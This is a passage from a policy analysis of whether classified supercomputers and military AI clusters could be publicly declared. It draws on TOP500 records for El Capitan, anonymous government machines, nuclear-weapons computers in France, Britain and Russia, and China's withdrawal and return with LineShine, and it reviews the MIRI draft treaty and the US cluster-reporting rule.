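They also list the tests that El Capitan ran before the laboratory accepted it from the manufacturer. Several of these resemble weapons work more closely than HPL does, including programs for fluid flow and for the movement of particles through matter. The report leaves out the results without giving a reason. They would show better than HPL how well the machine suits the laboratory's real work. HPL may be a good benchmark for declaring secret computers because it reveals little about what the owner does with them.

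Outsiders can still judge whether a classified machine's score is plausible if someone else owns the same hardware. Eni owns a machine of the same model as El Capitan, called HPC7. Its score works out to 41.6 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with 40.2 trillion for El Capitan. El Capitan is more than three times as large, and a slightly lower speed per chip is normal for a larger machine. Eni also has no obvious reason to help the laboratory exaggerate, so a large overstatement is unlikely. This comparison would not reveal an overstatement of a few per cent, and it would not help with a secret machine that uses custom chips.

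In principle, outsiders could run a stricter test, though the TOP500's rules don't require one. They could choose a new seed for the random numbers, send it to the site and time how long the solution took to come back. Checking a solution takes only about 2n² operations. For a problem of LineShine's size, that is about 12.5 million times less work than solving it, so an ordinary server could do the checking within days.

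This test would require a weapons laboratory to release the solution, which for LineShine's problem would take up about 300 megabytes. The laboratory might refuse to release so much data from a classified network, because someone could hide secrets in the last digits of the numbers. A correct answer would also not show whether the site had used a forbidden shortcut or which machine had done the calculation. A state could use a second, undeclared computer to produce the answer.

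It is not clear whether El Capitan's current score comes from the classified side. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2024 that NNSA planned one more full-scale HPL run before the move. That run could have produced the 1.809 exaflop/s that appeared a year later. But TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*, which accompanied the June 2025 list, still gave the old speed of 1.742 exaflop/s and the old core count. A result from before mid-March should have been ready for that list, so the new run more likely took place after the move.

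The independent reference page *El Capitan* reports that the second run included an 88th cabinet and guesses that this was the original test system. The cabinet's inclusion in the run does not show when the laboratory connected it.

The wording of the list does not settle the question either. TOP500 wrote in November 2025 that El Capitan "was remeasured", but in the same text it used that word for Frontier, whose score had not changed since the previous November. Neither TOP500 nor the laboratory's announcement gives the date of El Capitan's run or the network it used.

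If the benchmark was run before El Capitan moved to classified work, the laboratory has shown only that it will publish an earlier measurement of a machine that is now classified. It would then be a weaker model for a state whose military AI cluster is already in secret use.

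## Classified machines listed without an owner, or not listed at all

El Capitan's owner publishes its own name and the machine's size. Other owners of classified computers have listed a machine on the TOP500 anonymously or kept it off the list. These owners matter to the argument about military AI clusters because they may have had good reasons for secrecy that the weapons laboratories lack.

### The National Security Agency, 1993 to 1998

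The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, appeared by name in the first TOP500. TOP500's *National Security Agency* covers eleven consecutive lists, from June 1993 to June 1998, and gives the maker, processor count and speed of seven machines. It leaves the city blank and gives the segment, or sector, as "Classified". The fastest machine, a 512-processor CM-5 from Thinking Machines, reached 30.4 gigaflop/s (billion operations per second) and put the agency in fourth place on the first list. The agency never listed a faster machine under its name, so its best position fell to 34th by June 1996 and 491st by June 1998.

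Anyone who judged the agency's computing power by these entries would probably have badly underestimated it. TOP500's background report *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996) says that the list's compilers could not get detailed information from the agency but believed it had the largest Cray T3D ever built, with 1,024 processors. Their evidence was a set of results from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, test programs developed at NASA, which had been run on a T3D of that size before it went to a site described only as "classified". The results show that the machine existed and that its buyer was secret, but the compilers gave no evidence that the buyer was the National Security Agency.

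The compilers seem to have trusted the inference enough to include the T3D in the agency's total, which they put at 156.5 gigaflop/s. The agency's listed computers, excluding one from 1996, add up to 56.1. The remaining 100 or so is consistent with a T3D of that size. If the T3D does account for the difference, nearly two-thirds of the speed the compilers attributed to the agency belonged to a computer missing from its record. The T3D may have had a separate entry without an owner, but a reader who looked up the agency by name would not have found it.

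### Entries without an owner

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Top 10 Computing Powerhouses*, the second-fastest computer on the list in November 1997 was a Cray T3E that belonged to the "U.S. government" and whose location was classified. The fastest, a weapons-simulation machine called ASCI Red, was listed with its laboratory and city.

A smaller T3E from the same year belonged to a "Government Agency". TOP500's *T3E* shows the machine's score rising from 74.4 to 77.5 and then 86.7 gigaflop/s over three lists, always with 200 processors. Someone therefore kept submitting better results for a machine whose owner wanted to stay anonymous.

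Daukantas's *Energy holds supercomputing high ground* reported that 22 of the 75 US federal machines on the June 2000 list were classified machines with no agency named. Two of the 22 were in the top ten. One, in seventh place, was a T3E with 1,084 processors and a speed of 0.89 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second), the same figures as for a US Army machine in Minneapolis in eighth. The other, in tenth place, had 1,324 processors. It might have been the second-placed machine of 1997 after an upgrade, since that machine's model number suggests 1,248 processors, but a reader could not be sure without an owner's name.

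The top three machines in June 2000 were at Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos. These were also classified, according to Daukantas in *U.S. government owns seven of the 10 fastest computers*, but the US government made their owners and cities public. It hid the owners of two other machines in the same top ten.

Daukantas reports in *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers* that the federal total was again 75 that November, but the number of classified machines had fallen to 17. Some older machines may have become too slow for the list, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that agencies had become more open.

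Large anonymous machines were still appearing on the list more than a decade later. *TOP500 Nov2015*, a copy of the list data made for a course, includes a Cray CS-Storm that belonged to an unnamed part of the US government. The machine had entered the list at number ten in November 2014. Its entry gives a speed of 3.58 petaflop/s, a power draw of 1.5 megawatts and 72,800 cores, 62,400 of them in Nvidia K40 accelerators.

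A K40 has 15 of the units that the TOP500 counts as cores, so the machine had 4,160 accelerators. The remaining 10,400 cores belong to ten-core Intel processors, which makes 1,040 of those. The theoretical peak confirms the count:

- 4,160 accelerators × 1.43 teraflop/s = 5,948.8 teraflop/s
- 10,400 processor cores × 0.0176 teraflop/s = 183.04 teraflop/s
- Total: 6,131.84 teraflop/s

This matches the listed Rpeak to the last digit. An outsider could therefore learn as much about this machine's capacity as about El Capitan's, without knowing which agency owned it or where it was.

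In the November 2016 TOP500 list, as copied by Parallel.ru, an unnamed US government Cray with 225,984 cores ranked 31st, just ahead of a machine that the Air Force Research Laboratory listed under its own name. Other governments have had anonymous entries too. TOP500's *Government* covers an unnamed Russian site that was on the list from November 2009 to June 2011, and TOP500 ranked an unnamed British government machine 155th in June 2012.

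### The "Classified" segment

The "Classified" segment leaves out some machines that do classified work, so counting its entries would not give the total. El Capitan, for example, is in the "Research" segment. None of the 19 fastest machines in the June 2026 file by Meuer and colleagues was in "Classified". Eleven were in "Research", four in "Industry", two in "Academic" and two in "Others".

The submitter probably chose the segment on a form. The submission form for HPCG, a companion benchmark, offers "Classified" as one of six choices, and WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary* describes the same six segments in the TOP500 of November 2017.

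The count would not give the number of hidden owners either. The National Security Agency was in the "Classified" segment under its own name. TOP500's *Government Classified* describes a US site with no other name and no city, and lists it in the "Government" segment. The anonymous CS-Storm is also in that segment.

### Weapons establishments in France, Britain and Russia

France, Britain and Russia also use supercomputers to maintain nuclear weapons without explosive tests. Of the three, France's practice is closest to that of the United States. Its Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) has been on 63 of the 65 lists from June 1994 to June 2026, according to TOP500's *Commissariat a l'Energie Atomique (CEA)*. Some of these machines are civilian, and the TOP500 lists all of CEA under "Research", so it doesn't show which ones are for weapons. CEA's *Computing centres machines*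 explains that the Tera series is used to design and guarantee nuclear weapons without testing, and that its successor, EXA1, serves nuclear defence programmes.

CEA's military division has even advertised its place on the TOP500. In a joint announcement with the division, the manufacturer Atos (2021) reported that CEA-HF, the first part of EXA1, had ranked 14th. The announcement listed 12,960 processors with 64 cores each. The TOP500's core count implies 12,660, so the benchmark run may not have used 300 of them, just as El Capitan's run may not have used the whole machine.

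The second part of EXA1, CEA-HE, uses Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a processor with an H100-family accelerator. Its core count corresponds to exactly 2,688 of these chips, or very roughly 2,700 H100-equivalents. insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS NVIDIA-Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024) said it was designed for the military division's simulation programme and gave an expected score of about 60 petaflop/s. Its score on the list is now 90.8 petaflop/s. France has therefore published, and apparently updated, the size of a weapons computer that uses much the same chips as an AI cluster.

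Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the warheads for the country's Trident missiles, has also listed machines under its own name, though less regularly. A Cray XT3 at AWE with 2,652 cores ranked 31st on the June 2006 TOP500 list. That entry covered about a third of the full order, which AWE staff had disclosed in *AWE HPC Benchmark, 2005* (Bell, Munday and Hudson, 2006) as 3,936 nodes with two cores each, or 7,872 cores, due to be fully operational late that year.

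TOP500 ranked a smaller AWE machine 451st in June 2010 and another, Spruce A, 41st in June 2014. Data Center Dynamics reported that AWE had installed three systems of Spruce A's type and gave their memory, peak speed and power draw, but the data centre's layout and the amount of data it held were classified. The published speed and power match Spruce A's TOP500 entry alone, so it is unclear whether they include the other two systems. In 2019 AWE's supplier announced a successor, Vulcan, with an expected speed of more than 7 petaflop/s, according to HPCwire's *U.K.'s AWE Selects Cray Shasta with AMD CPUs to Support Security* (2019).

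Russia designs nuclear weapons at VNIIEF, an institute in the closed city of Sarov that belongs to the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. In March 2011 the news agency ITAR-TASS reported that Rosatom had a new supercomputer in Sarov with a sustained speed of 780 teraflop/s, enough for 12th place in the world. insideHPC's *Russians Enter Petaflop Era with Rosatom Super* (2011) relayed the report and noted that the ranking was unofficial.

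The Sarov machine did not appear at that speed on the next list, in June 2011. Lomonosov, at Moscow State University, moved up to 13th place on that list after an upgrade, as Шахнович (2011) reported. It was the highest-ranked Russian machine, at about 674 teraflop/s, so a 780 teraflop/s machine in Sarov would have ranked above it. The unnamed Russian government site on the list had only 45.5 teraflop/s. Russia had disclosed the Sarov machine's capacity through the press, but apparently without submitting a benchmark result to support the figure.

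| Establishment | Machine | List | Rank | Rmax (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, France | Tera-1 | June 2002 | 4 | 4.0 |
| CEA, France | Tera-10 | June 2006 | 5 | 42.9 |
| CEA, France | Tera-100 | November 2010 | 6 | 1,050 |
| CEA, France | CEA-HF | November 2021 | 14 | 23,200 |
| CEA, France | CEA-HE | June 2026 | 29 | 90,790 |
| AWE, Britain | Cray XT3 | June 2006 | 31 | 11.8 |
| AWE, Britain | Bullx B500 | June 2010 | 451 | 26.2 |
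| AWE, Britain | Spruce A | June 2014 | 41 | 959 |
| VNIIEF, Russia | Sarov machine | No entry at the claimed speed | – | 780 (claimed) |

### The machines nobody can count

Owners choose whether to list their machines, so outsiders do not know how many classified machines have never been on the list. The 22 anonymous American machines of June 2000 could have been nearly all the classified computers fast enough to qualify, or a small fraction of them. Absence from the list does not imply secrecy, since most commercial AI clusters are missing too.

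The gaps matter because owners who expect publication to do harm are more likely to keep their machines off the list. Publication may therefore look harmless partly because the owners with the most to lose never tried it. The best test of whether military AI clusters can be declared would be cases in which an agency considered publishing and decided against it, but those decisions are usually secret.

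Some owners with important secrets do publish. Warhead designs are among the most closely guarded secrets, yet the United States, Britain and France have all listed the computers they use to simulate warheads. Whether a machine's size would reveal anything about the work, and whether its owner benefits from publicity, probably matter more than the importance of the secrets. A weapons laboratory can use a high ranking to recruit scientists and to show that the deterrent is competently managed, while an intelligence agency has less reason to want attention.

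The states that publish are also self-selected. The three that have named their weapons computers are allies, while Russia seems to have kept the Sarov machine's score off the list and Chinese owners have withheld large machines from it. An AI agreement would have to include states that do not trust each other, and disclosures by three allies are weak evidence of what such states would accept.

The record therefore shows only that some classified computing can be disclosed. An intelligence agency could accept the example of El Capitan and still argue that its own cluster is different.

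### Declaring a machine without its owner

A supporter of declarations could reply that such an agency need not name itself. Rival states may care more about how much computing a country has than about which ministry owns it, and the anonymous entries on the TOP500 usually give the country. A state could, for example, declare a cluster of 4,160 accelerators of a certain model without naming the agency or the town. Some owners who would never publish as much as Livermore does might agree to that.

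An entry listed without an owner would be much harder to check. The sample checks that TOP500 describes require direct contact with the site, and whoever supplied the information may be unable to arrange that if the site is secret.

Even counting anonymous machines is difficult. TOP500 lists two clusters from 2005 at one unnamed American site, each with 420 cores and a speed of 1,960.1 gigaflop/s. The site called "Government Classified" has two such pairs, and the CS-Storm has an apparent twin in the November 2015 data. Separate benchmark runs rarely agree to the last digit, so somebody probably copied a score. The owner may have bought two identical machines and tested only one, or someone may have entered the same machine twice. An outsider cannot tell which, and under an agreement that limited computing capacity, the extra machine could put a state over its limit.

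Checking that a declaration is complete is harder still. When the owner and site are public, outsiders can compare the declaration with purchase orders, buildings and power supplies. They could tell that AWE's 2006 entry covered a third of its order only because AWE's name was on both. They have nothing to compare an anonymous entry with. If a state declared five clusters without locations and inspectors then found a large data centre they had not known about, the state could claim that it was one of the five.

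A state could avoid this by giving the locations to inspectors in confidence and leaving them out of the public register. The inspectors could then check the entries, but the state would have to trust them with the information the anonymous entries were meant to protect.

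## China's departure from the list and its return

Chinese machines held first place on the TOP500 from 2013 to 2017, first Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou and then Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. Chinese owners later stopped entering their fastest computers, and no Chinese machine led the list again until LineShine in June 2026.

The US government alleges that China has used some of the listed machines for work on nuclear weapons, though the allegations are narrower than they sound and differ from machine to machine. If China has done so, then a rival of the United States has also published the size of computers used for such work, which would give supporters of AI declarations a much better example than Britain or France.

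### The American allegations

The allegations appear in notices that add organisations to the Entity List, a US export blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to anyone on it. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is, or might become, involved in activities contrary to US interests. This standard is far lower than proof, and the notices about supercomputers give few of the facts behind the allegations.

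The most direct nuclear allegation dates from February 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha. It also blacklisted the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, where the university's Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 computers stood. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) said that NUDT had built the two machines with American chips and boards, and that they were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It did not say who believed this, what the machines had calculated or which centre had run the calculations.

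Four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) restated the claim about NUDT, whose machines were now "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". The same notice blacklisted Sugon, a computer manufacturer in Beijing, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi, but not for nuclear work. It said Sugon "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users". The Jiangnan Institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff.

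In April 2021 the United States blacklisted Wuxi's national supercomputing centre, the home of Sunway TaihuLight, along with the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou and three chip companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) accused all seven together of supporting the Chinese armed forces, China's military modernisation "and/or its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Because of the "and/or", the allegation could be true even if none of the seven had any connection to weapons of mass destruction. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, mentioned nuclear and hypersonic weapons in a statement from the US Department of Commerce (2021), but as examples of what supercomputers in general are useful for.

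The United States has made a specific nuclear allegation about the Tianhe machines, a much vaguer one that covers the Sunway centre, and a military but non-nuclear one about Sugon.

Chinese accounts of the centres emphasise civilian science. Liu (2026), in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, reported for CNN that the Shenzhen centre lists climate modelling, engineering simulation, drug discovery, neuroscience and AI among LineShine's uses. The 2015 notice gives the Guangzhou centre an address at Sun Yat-sen University. Neither fact excludes military work, since a university machine can also run military jobs.

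TOP500 itself credits Tianhe-2A, the upgraded version of Tianhe-2, to NUDT, a military university, so the public evidence of a military connection does not come only from American officials. It is also reasonable to expect that China simulates nuclear weapons somewhere, because it has them and announced a halt to explosive tests in 1996, which leaves its scientists with much the same problem as Livermore's. But neither point shows that Tianhe-2 was used for this work.

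China's listed machines cannot count as a second example of a state declaring its weapons computers. NNSA puts its own name on El Capitan's entry, and the laboratory lists weapon certification among the machine's purposes. The claim about Tianhe-2 appears in notices from a rival government that was justifying a trade restriction and did not publish its evidence. The claim may well be true. The Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, has a seat on the committee, so people who know what such simulations require could have examined the case, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

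### What stopped, and when

Accounts of China's withdrawal give three dates. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) puts it in 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* around 2021, and Reuters' *China dethrones US in supercomputer race, but experts question AI edge* (2026) in 2023. The lists show that Chinese owners stopped submitting some kinds of machine earlier than others.

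2017 is too early a date for China's departure from the list. It was the last year a Chinese machine led the list before LineShine, which may be where the date comes from. In November 2018 Depei Qian, the chief scientist of China's national supercomputing project, was still telling an international conference about three prototypes for exascale machines, which can reach an exaflop/s. Feldman (2018), in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*, reported that Qian talked for 45 minutes and went into the prototypes' hardware. In June 2019 China had 219 systems on the list and the United States had 116, according to Meng and Chen in *What you need to know about the Chinese supercomputer firms*.

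China's fastest new machines were already missing from that June 2019 list. The South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* cites unnamed people familiar with the decision, who said that Chinese decision makers had held back the newest Sugon computers to avoid aggravating trade tensions. They claimed that the machines were more than 50 per cent faster than the best American ones. The United States blacklisted Sugon on 24 June, after the list was published, so the blacklisting cannot have caused the decision, though the earlier action against the Tianhe centres could have contributed.

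Owners of smaller Chinese machines kept submitting them to the list. According to TOP500 (2019), China's share of the list's total speed rose from 29.9 per cent in June to 31.9 per cent in November. One of the new entries that November, submitted within five months of Sugon's blacklisting, was a Sugon machine built the same year that belonged to an unnamed government agency in Beijing.

That machine also shows how a country can gradually disappear from the list without anyone withdrawing its machines. TOP500's *Government Agency (S)* gives its speed as 1.815 petaflop/s throughout. The machine entered in 207th place, but as owners elsewhere submitted faster ones, it fell to 290th after a year, 404th after two and 479th after three, and was off the list by the next edition.

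New Chinese entries then almost stopped. In 2022, a Chinese scientist involved in submissions told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). China still had 173 systems on the list. TechSpot counted one addition from China in 2023, and Digitimes reported none in November 2024, when 63 Chinese systems remained (Data Center Dynamics, *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers with no exascale systems*). China has 18 systems on the latest list and ranks seventh among countries (Qazinform, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*, 2026).

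| List | Systems in China | Systems in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 | 116 | Meng and Chen |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 | South China Morning Post |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 | TechSpot |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 | Data Center Dynamics |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | Qazinform |

China's departure from the list is best dated to 2019 for its fastest machines and 2023 for submissions in general. The date of 2021 fits when China's first exascale computers began running without appearing on the list.

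Chinese manufacturers remained on the list throughout. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) reported that Lenovo was submitting machines located abroad while owners in China submitted none. A year later, Digitimes counted 161 Lenovo-built systems on the list. Only 63 of all the listed systems were in China, so at least 98 of Lenovo's were in other countries.

Export controls also made it harder for Chinese owners to buy fast chips, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. This probably explains part of the fall in the number of Chinese machines on the list, but it cannot explain the absence of large machines that Chinese scientists were already using.

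### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

Two such machines are Sunway OceanLight, from the Wuxi centre, and Tianhe-3, from the Tianjin centre. Foreign specialists learned about them mainly from scientific work. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* reports that researchers entered results from both for the Gordon Bell Prize, although nobody had submitted either machine to the TOP500. Dongarra confirmed in South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the list's compilers had not received benchmark results for them.

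A paper about a large calculation normally reports how many processors the calculation used, which gives a lower limit on the size of the machine. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that papers had given specialists a general idea of what the Chinese computers could do. Some American experts said the Sunway machine had 39 million cores, about four times as many as Frontier, which then led the TOP500.

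LineShine's papers and benchmark entry are both public, so they give an idea of how accurate such estimates can be. The largest scientific run with a stated node count in Dongarra's report used 20,480 nodes, while the benchmark used the equivalent of 22,680. An estimate based only on the scientific runs would have been about 10 per cent too low. Tom's Hardware gave 20,480 as the machine's total, perhaps because its writer had found the figure in an account of such a run.

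This method works only if scientists use nearly the whole machine and publish the result. It would not have revealed a Chinese counterpart of El Capitan that was closed to outside researchers from its first day. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 became known because their users wanted credit for their science. Some of the work done on them was public, but their owners did not publish an official speed, which is almost the opposite of Livermore's practice.

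China also has a national ranking, the Top 100, which discloses less than the TOP500. The 2024 edition, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, includes a machine with 190,000 cores and a speed of 87 petaflop/s whose owner is listed only as "Server Provider". The combined speed of all the machines was 1.406 exaflop/s, barely more than the 1.398 of the year before. The ranking contains no exascale computer, though a single one would account for most of that total.

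### Why the owners stopped

Tom's Hardware reports that Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit their machines. This is the most direct account of an order not to submit, but it is second-hand and does not identify who gave it. Dongarra had only speculated about the motive in his interview with the South China Morning Post, suggesting that first place might draw attention to China and lead the United States to restrict technology further. insideHPC calls this the consensus theory.

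Chinese sources also suggest that fear of sanctions led to China's departure from the list. The anonymous scientist who spoke of a halt blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The same week, a commentary in the Global Times, a tabloid affiliated with the Communist Party's main newspaper, warned that Chinese companies that excelled on the TOP500 might end up on the American blacklist. Neither source is a statement of official policy, but together with the accounts of Dongarra's colleagues, they make this the best-supported explanation.

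The owners had some reason for this fear. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported in 2015 that US regulators had refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, which had led the list since June 2013. Seven months after Qian described the three exascale prototypes in public, the United States took action against Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT, which it identified as the three organisations leading China's exascale development.

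None of this proves that publication caused the sanctions. US officials would surely have noticed a Chinese customer buying tens of thousands of Intel processors, even without a public ranking. Staying off the list did not prevent sanctions either. The United States blacklisted the Wuxi centre in 2021, two years after Chinese owners began withholding their best machines. Secrecy may have spared China some hostile headlines without keeping much information from American agencies.

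### LineShine's return

Commentators have suggested several reasons why LineShine's owner submitted it after years of Chinese silence.

The Shenzhen centre emphasised the technology, calling the machine a "historic leap" in overcoming foreign restrictions and building a hardware and software system under Chinese control, in a statement that Liu quotes. Tom's Hardware concluded that a computer without Western parts gives the United States nothing to cut off. That would make publication safer, but home-made chips can be only part of the explanation, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also used processors designed in China and their owners kept them off the list. A Chinese design can still depend on a foreign factory, so LineShine's supply may be more secure than the earlier machines' supply was, but nobody outside the project can confirm that.

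Tom's Hardware also relayed a report, without naming its source, that the developers had used no public funding, and argued that this lowered the political risk of disclosure. The funding claim is difficult to assess because LineShine stands in a national centre, while Dongarra names a limited company, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as one of its builders. Private funding would offer little protection anyway, because the Entity List notices were about what organisations did and whom they served, and they included companies such as Sugon.

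Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, thought the owner wanted recognition. He told Reuters that the speed did not surprise him but the decision to submit it did. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation argued that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. The Shenzhen centre did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Dongarra, who has no obvious stake in China's message, partly agreed with it. *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Ling, 2026) reports that he told the newspaper China could develop technology as good as the existing kind, or better, despite the controls.

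LineShine's owner may also have been more willing to have it listed because further US sanctions could do little additional harm. The 2021 notice blacklisted the Shenzhen centre, giving "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as one of its other names, and applied a presumption that the United States would refuse any licence. LineShine's builders were therefore already under heavy sanctions when they began developing its hardware, which Dongarra dates to 2023. But the Wuxi centre has been in the same position since 2021 and has not submitted OceanLight.

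Recognition is probably the most convincing reason, because it explains why the owner chose this machine. LineShine could take first place by more than 20 per cent with a design that China could present as its own. The other explanations cover why publishing had come to have few drawbacks, but not why anyone wanted to publish.

After deciding to publish, the owner also let outsiders see the machine. Dongarra inspected it in person before the list came out, according to The Indian Express' *China Takes Supercomputer Crown From U.S. for First Time Since 2017*. His visit is good evidence that a very large computer exists in Shenzhen, but he could not have judged its speed by looking at it.

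### What each owner withholds

LineShine's builders advertise its calculations but do not name the company that made its chips, whereas Livermore names the companies that made El Capitan's chips and network but keeps the weapons calculations secret.

Dongarra's report details the advertised work. Scientists have used LineShine to model the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice at a resolution of one kilometre, and to simulate earthquakes and the flow of air around a complete aircraft. One team simulated a brain with 86 billion neurons, and another searched ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Six of the projects are finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize or its climate counterpart.

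The processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are not public. Jon Peddie Research has attributed the chip to Huawei. Tom's Hardware regards SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, as the obvious candidate for making it, but only because export restrictions rule out the alternatives. Both facts would be valuable to an export-control official because they would show which factory to watch and which equipment suppliers to restrict.

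Livermore has no comparable reason to hide AMD's name, because a rival that learns it cannot easily stop AMD from selling chips to the laboratory. Each owner seems to withhold the facts that an adversary could use against it, and those facts depend more on the owner's situation than on the type of machine. A declaration form modelled on El Capitan's entry would require owners to name the chip manufacturer. China might lose a supplier by disclosing this, a risk the United States does not face.

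The public record of LineShine's work is also less complete than it looks. The search for drug compounds took 22.6 hours, or about a quarter of one per cent of a year. A machine could run dozens of publicised projects like this and still have most of its time free for undisclosed work. The published applications show that LineShine does civilian science on a very large scale, but they do not rule out other uses. The US allegation against its owner is not proof of such uses either.

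### Disclosure that invites sanctions

The American record supports the premise of "no evident harm" reasonably well, but El Capitan's owner had little to fear from foreign sanctions. Chinese owners apparently believed that publication would put their supply of chips at risk, rather than expose their calculations. Whether or not they were right, most Chinese machines disappeared from the list because of that belief. The premise is therefore safest when limited to owners who can't be punished for having the machine.

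A voluntary register of AI clusters would probably face a worse version of the same difficulty. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. A Chinese owner who had obtained such chips despite the controls could not truthfully declare them without admitting it and pointing investigators to the supplier. Even an owner with lawful hardware would be showing the United States which sites to consider for its next round of restrictions.

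Negotiators could try to keep declarations from leading to sanctions by forbidding members to use them when choosing targets, or by letting owners declare the amount of computing without the make of the chips. The ban would be hard to enforce, because officials who have read a declaration cannot forget it and can usually find another reason to act. Leaving out the make of the chips would remove one of the best ways to check the figures, since outsiders could no longer compare the cluster with other machines that use the same chips.

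The episode leaves open whether China would obey a binding duty to declare its supercomputers. The machines' owners had never promised to submit them to the list, so they broke no commitment when they stopped. If a treaty required every member to declare, listing a machine would no longer single out its owner as the most obvious target for restrictions, and omitting one would be a violation with its own consequences. A state that avoids a voluntary ranking could reasonably accept such terms in return for information about its rivals.

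China's return to the list with LineShine is equally weak evidence that China would comply. The owner chose a machine that ranked first and submitted it when the timing suited the owner. LineShine is still the only Chinese exascale computer on the list.

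## What a declaration of an AI cluster would have to contain

A binding duty to declare AI clusters would need a legal text defining which machines count and what their owners must report. Researchers have drafted one for an international agreement, and the US government briefly imposed a reporting duty. Neither requires a benchmark score, and the draft agreement requires much information that no TOP500 entry contains.

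### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI model, and it would require a register of computers so that the ban could be enforced.

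The threshold for the register is very low. States would have to declare any linked set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone cheating with an undeclared cluster below the threshold would make little progress. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, have a fast network between them or work on the same task. The draft's examples of clusters above the threshold include "every supercomputer", so the register would have to include El Capitan and university supercomputers that do no AI work.

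Each state would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities and send a register of them to a new international technical body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction.

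Inspectors would have continuous access to check how owners used the chips. Under the draft, sites that matter to national security could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, particularly of large computers that have nothing to do with AI, but would still require proof that these computers were not doing forbidden work. They concede that other states might think the lighter checks unfair. A military cluster would still have the same entry in the register as a commercial one, because the leniency applies only to inspections.

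The draft's article on the register does not require states to publish it. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent a classified agreement attached to the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were. A military owner would therefore disclose more than Livermore does about El Capitan, but to a much smaller audience. Some owners would find this easier to accept than a public entry, but others would find it harder because that audience would be the rivals they most want to keep the information from.

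### The American reporting duty

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies and other organisations to tell the US Department of Commerce about any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or owned, including its location and computing power (Federal Register, 2024). The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in one data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 101,000 H100s, or more than 6,000 times MIRI's threshold.

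The gap exists because the two texts have different purposes. MIRI wants to ensure that no undeclared cluster could be used to break a ban, whereas the Department of Commerce wanted to know which American companies could build the most powerful models and whether the defence industry could rely on them.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to file these reports every quarter, covering what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. The bureau would treat the reports as confidential. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would raise the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and the bureau would send follow-up questions after each notification. The order's reporting clause made no special provision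 for military sites. The order left the governance of military and intelligence AI to a separate national security memorandum.

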